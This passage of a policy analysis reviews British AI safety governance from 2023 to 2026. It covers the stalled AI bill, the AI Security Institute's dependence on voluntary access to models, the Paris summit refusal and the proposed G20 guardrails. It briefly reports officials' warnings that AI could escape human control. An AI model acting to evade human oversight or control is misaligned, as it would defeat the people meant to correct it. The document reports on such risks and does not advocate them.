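In opposition, Labour sided with the critics. Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory one that required companies to share their test results. In its manifesto that June, the party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and it listed no AI bill. Kyle still promised one in November, saying it would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding and give AISI independence from ministers.

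No bill followed. By June 2025, the Guardian reported, ministers had delayed it by at least another year because Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Other reports linked the delay to relations with Washington.

Under Burnham the government has moved further from a bill, despite growing pressure for one. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more open-ended in a letter to the Commons business committee on 23 September, writing that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

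At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan justified this by claiming Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

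Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain. Most of the critics worried about models that companies train in America or China and then sell everywhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

The strongest official criticism came from Parliament on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Among other things, the framework does not provide for evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting, statutory powers to obtain models or any power to halt deployment. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so the criticism was not partisan. It recommended a legal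 duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. But it conceded that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### The treaty Britain signed

Britain did join one binding agreement on AI during this period, though it did not come from the summits. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Starmer's government signed that day, as did the United States and the EU. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever public bodies use AI, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.

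The convention shows that governments could agree on legal duties less than a year after Bletchley. It is closer to what Mittelstadt wanted than to what Miotti wanted. It sets no limits on the training of frontier models, exempts national security, and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. Signing the treaty does not bind a country to its duties, and as of mid-November 2026 Britain had not ratified it. Rights groups were still asking Burnham to do so. Of everything the government has already agreed to, the convention would be the easiest to turn into law.

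### AISI and access by goodwill

AISI is the best test of Sunak's approach, because nearly everything it has done with unreleased models has depended on companies' consent. Companies were slow to give it access at first. Four leading developers had promised at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, DSIT answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

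Access later improved a good deal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and with attracting skilled researchers to government on lower pay than companies offer. Safety groups around the world use its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. A new regulator that started with contested powers and legal disputes would probably not have achieved as much in three years. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's access is under threat, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

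That weakness became obvious in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. According to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the company declined to submit the model to AISI before the launch, though it gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. A security institute would particularly want to examine a powerful model with relaxed safeguards.

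A second report followed within weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed Politico's account that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation by publication. But a senior US official defended the practice to Politico, calling it "our policy with every new frontier model".

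On these accounts, neither company broke a promise. The Bletchley plan gave the leading role to the country where a model is developed, and the Seoul commitments refer to companies' home governments. An American company that submits its models to American testers first, or only to them, can claim to be following both. The texts Britain had negotiated gave its own institute no particular right to test the models it most needed to test.

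AISI still has access to some new models. In early December it reported that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). That alone doesn't establish that it had the tools before their release.

AISI's directors had meanwhile become more worried about the models themselves. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable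 systems. Sunak had defended waiting by arguing that governments did not yet understand the technology. Three years later, the institute he founded to provide that understanding was warning ministers of a growing risk and unproven safeguards.

Burnham published the letter the next day and told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, followed up by pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept such principles. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, according to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But the Prime Minister's Office described only asking companies to be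 transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluation, and a company can decline both.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Burnham's ministers now argue against legislation mainly on the grounds that Britain could lose access to AI models. Constantin reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He rejected a legal duty to test models before release and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes the same priorities, with an international agreement first and domestic legislation later.

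This is a more serious argument than Narayan's, and there is some evidence for it. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. If the AI Act explains the difference, regulation does hold back some releases, though a gap of four percentage points is far from losing frontier AI. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether that would work depends on how much companies value British customers and whether the US government would let them comply.

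The events of September make Reynolds's position harder to defend, because AISI reportedly lost early access even though Britain had no frontier AI law. A British statute, however, could not have overridden a request from the White House.

The government has also been less consistent than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, on Smith's reading, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The power would apply where an essential service, such as an energy company, relied on the model. Smith opposes the clause and says Parliament had almost no time to examine it. The critics would see it as the first real compulsion in British policy on frontier models. On 30 November the bill had still not passed, and the Prime Minister's Office mentioned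 hospitals, power suppliers and data centres in its list of what the bill would do, but not the testing of AI models.

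## The charge of a turn toward Washington and security

Critics say that after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Starmer's government stopped leading on AI safety and began to follow the United States. They mainly cite its refusal to sign the Paris statement on 11 February and the renaming of AISI three days later. Britain's dependence on American companies, and on a White House that can influence what those companies share, also contributes to this criticism.

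### The refusal in Paris

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact issued a press statement on the day of the refusal, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), in which Andrew Dudfield argued that ministers risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility as a world leader" in safe and trustworthy AI. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, told Computer Weekly that 88 per cent of the technology experts it surveyed in 2024 wanted the government to take a lead on global ethical standards, "whether that's through a declaration or not".

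Other critics could not tell what ministers objected to in the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the 2023 open letter, wondered whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

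The government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal adequately with "harder questions" about national security. A Press Association report published by LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), has the fullest version of Downing Street's denial. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, adding that the decision was based on Britain's own interest in balancing opportunity and security. The government also pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

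Ministers were still giving this explanation five months later. Lord Effingham asked about the refusal in the House of Lords on 7 July 2025, and Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied by letter on 24 July. She repeated both objections almost word for word but did not explain what clearer governance would look like or which security questions the signatories should have answered.

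### Deference or consistency

If the government's account is right, Britain was being consistent. It had founded the summits to deal with dangerous frontier models, and the Paris statement gave that subject one short paragraph. Some of the government's own critics thought the text was weak on safety. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that it failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and had "no tools" for holding companies accountable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about security and the pace of progress. (Amodei was not a disinterested witness, since his company announced an agreement with the British government that same week.)

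The two governments also gave contrasting reasons. Britain said it wanted more clarity on governance, while the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Sustainability was a low priority for the Trump administration, so Britain's support for the separate agreement on sustainability is evidence against the idea that it simply copied American positions.

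The evidence for deference is circumstantial and does not prove Starmer's motive. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, there were reports before the summit closed that Britain would not sign, after the US had raised concerns about the wording, including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Guardian quoted an unnamed Labour MP who thought Britain had little room to do anything but follow the US and feared that American companies might otherwise stop working with AISI. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, was one of the few groups to praise the refusal. It "cautiously" welcomed the decision, partly for a reason that Downing Street denied: it would keep open opportunities to work with American partners.

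More fundamentally, the official explanation accounts for disappointment with the statement much better than for refusal to sign it. Britain had written much of the Bletchley Declaration, which also had no machinery for global governance. Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had joined the Bletchley plan for testing models, and all of them signed in Paris. Because the statement created no legal duties, Britain could have signed and published its reservations. Its complaints about the text were reasonable and may well have been sincere, but a wish to avoid standing apart from Washington better explains its refusal to sign.

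Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the funding, open-source tools and data-sharing plans launched in Paris were "far more important than the communique". If he is right, Britain's refusal to sign did more damage to its own image than to the summit's practical work.

### From safety to security

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he described a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

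The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* notes that Sunak promised the institute a broader remit in 2023, to explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. Birtwistle told the newspaper that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias "explicitly cut out", and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI.

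Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, the American research institute that had backed the 2023 open letter, feared instead that officials would carry out superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve frontier models for defence before they were ready. She accepted that AISI might usefully investigate the dangers of using the models there, since adversaries could exploit their cyber vulnerabilities or extract sensitive data from their training. But she argued that evaluators must be insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release as AISI's new name. AISI also tested Anthropic's models.

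Writing on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) answered the objection about bias. He said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, the checking of AI products for safety and reliability. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further and said that the new name reflected the priorities AISI's staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, had already said in the press release that security had been the focus "from the start".

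Hogarth's claim is half right. Security was always the larger part of AISI's work, but its first evaluation plans also included harm to society. Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, that AISI had even invited grant applications on subjects like the manipulation of public opinion and bias in AI systems for transport and emergency services. Kyle's assurance in February that the institute's work "won't change" therefore doesn't fit well with his announcement that it would not work on bias.

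His point about other programmes is also weaker than it appears. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition that Sunak's government had launched in 2023 with up to £400,000, a tiny fraction of what it gave the taskforce that became AISI. The competition helped organisations find and correct bias in particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and health care. That work is useful, and arguably closer to where people suffer discrimination than laboratory tests of a frontier model are. But it did not replace a government team with access to frontier models.

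Meyer read the new name as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The promise to avoid both bias and freedom of speech gives him some support, because it looks like reassurance for an American audience. Freedom of speech had not been one of AISI's published subjects, but it was a preoccupation of Vance, who had told the Paris summit that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and must not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". But the US government only dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, four months after Britain, so Kyle was anticipating American policy more than copying it.

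Meyer also thought that AISI no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control, but later events proved him wrong. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The warning AISI's directors sent to Burnham in November 2026 was mainly about control. The renaming removed from the institute's remit the social harms that most worried the signatories of the 2023 open letter, but left the existential risks in place.

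There is a respectable argument for a narrower focus on security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, suggested that governance focused on security risks might prove more practical once broad agreement among the major powers looked distant. Governments that disagree about fairness or free expression can still share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons. Kyle's version was less neutral. He praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously" and called on the democratic world to maintain its leadership in AI, whereas Sunak had made a point of inviting China to Bletchley.

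Kyle also instructed AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model. Any British government could defend, on security grounds, testing Chinese models as closely as American ones, and doing so would also suit Washington.

### Dealings with Washington after February 2025

The rest of Starmer's time in office is a better test of the charge than one week in February. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the Paris refusal as a reversal, because Labour had planned to regulate AI. Later that month the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed their AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government said it was still committed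 to legislation, and Twycross wrote in July that it was "clear in our ambition" to bring a bill forward. She added that any law must fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". With Washington opposed to regulation, that condition could postpone a bill indefinitely. Kyle's wish for a broader bill covering copyright was a separate reason for delay, and both reasons could easily have contributed.

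In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. It provided for AISI to work closely with its American counterpart. American companies also announced investments in Britain worth about £31 billion. Three months later the US suspended the deal. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated that, in wider trade talks, Britain had not made concessions on its food standards or its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology firms.

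The episode complicates the charge of deference, because Britain had apparently refused concessions that mattered a lot to Washington. It is also awkward for the government, because if ministers had kept quiet about AI regulation to protect the relationship, they got little security in return. The White House reportedly asked companies in September 2026 to hold back new models from AISI, which suggests the same.

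The clearest test came in New Delhi in February 2026, when India hosted the fourth summit. Britain and the United States both endorsed its closing declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI, skills, economic growth and trust. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the text it endorsed is unlikely to have contained much. It is therefore difficult to see how the declaration met the objections that had kept Britain from signing in Paris, and ministers would probably have refused again if they had applied the same standard.

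Britain has made the same choice as the United States on the main declaration at all four summits. At Bletchley and Seoul this meant little, since the Biden administration shared most of Sunak's views on frontier AI. The last two summits are stronger evidence of deference, because Britain's stated requirements seem to have changed when the American position did. Other explanations are possible. India is an important trading partner, and Starmer may not have wanted a second public quarrel with a host. Still, the record fits deference better than it fits the reasons Britain gave in Paris.

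By the spring of 2026 Starmer's ministers were also looking for other partners. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, had interested other governments. Full Fact's prediction of lost credibility does not seem to have come true for AISI, whose technical reputation survived both the refusal in Paris and its change of name.

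### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham has been more willing than Starmer to disagree with Trump in public. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

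The disagreement did not spoil their first meeting, held the same day. Lawless (2026), in *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*, quoted Trump as saying that relations were "more up than they were with your last prime minister". Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats had assured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that Burnham used the visit to announce work on an AI defence partnership with the US. So far, Burnham has argued for international rules while avoiding unilateral steps that American companies or officials would resent.

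His main proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office published its four guardrails on 30 November:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
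- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three are close to what Sunak's government wanted from Bletchley and Seoul, so Britain has kept its original concern with frontier risk despite its turn toward Washington. None of the four mentions bias, discrimination or employment. Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise, and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

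Washington had already set out its opposition on 1 September, when it hosted a G20 meeting on AI in North Carolina and said it would press members not to create new institutions for governing the technology. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called this an effective procedural argument because it would stop other governments from building bodies that could write rules. The G20 cannot compel its members, but Stan thought even an agreed sentence about international oversight would give national governments something to cite when they regulate at home.

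Burnham may have left himself a way round this, since none of the four guardrails requires a new international body and existing institutes such as AISI could do the checking. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards. Burnham hopes to repeat the success of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency in 2009 to bring governments together on financial regulation. But Brown was acting after a crisis that had already cost his counterparts a great deal of money, and the American government also wanted an agreement. The analysis lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, tight deadlines and disputes inside Burnham's government as obstacles.

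The leaders' summit in Manchester is not due until November 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggested that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, as his priorities had in his first four months. Burnham has warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. If he is right about the pace, a voluntary compact that is still a year away is a slow response.

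Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, has assessed Britain's options twice since Burnham took office. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argued that other middle powers increasingly recognised the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, said that Britain could use the G20 to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needed the US and China on board.

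The two recommendations are compatible but have different limits. Middle powers can pool their testing expertise and agree common standards without Washington's permission, and Canada had already signalled before the North Carolina meeting that it would argue for public trust and safety. But their agreement would not directly cover most frontier models. Waiting for both the US and China to join would cover nearly all the models but give each government a veto. China may be easier to bring in than its rivalry with the US suggests, since it endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. But the Bletchley testing plan, the closest precedent for the independent checks Burnham now wants, did not include China.
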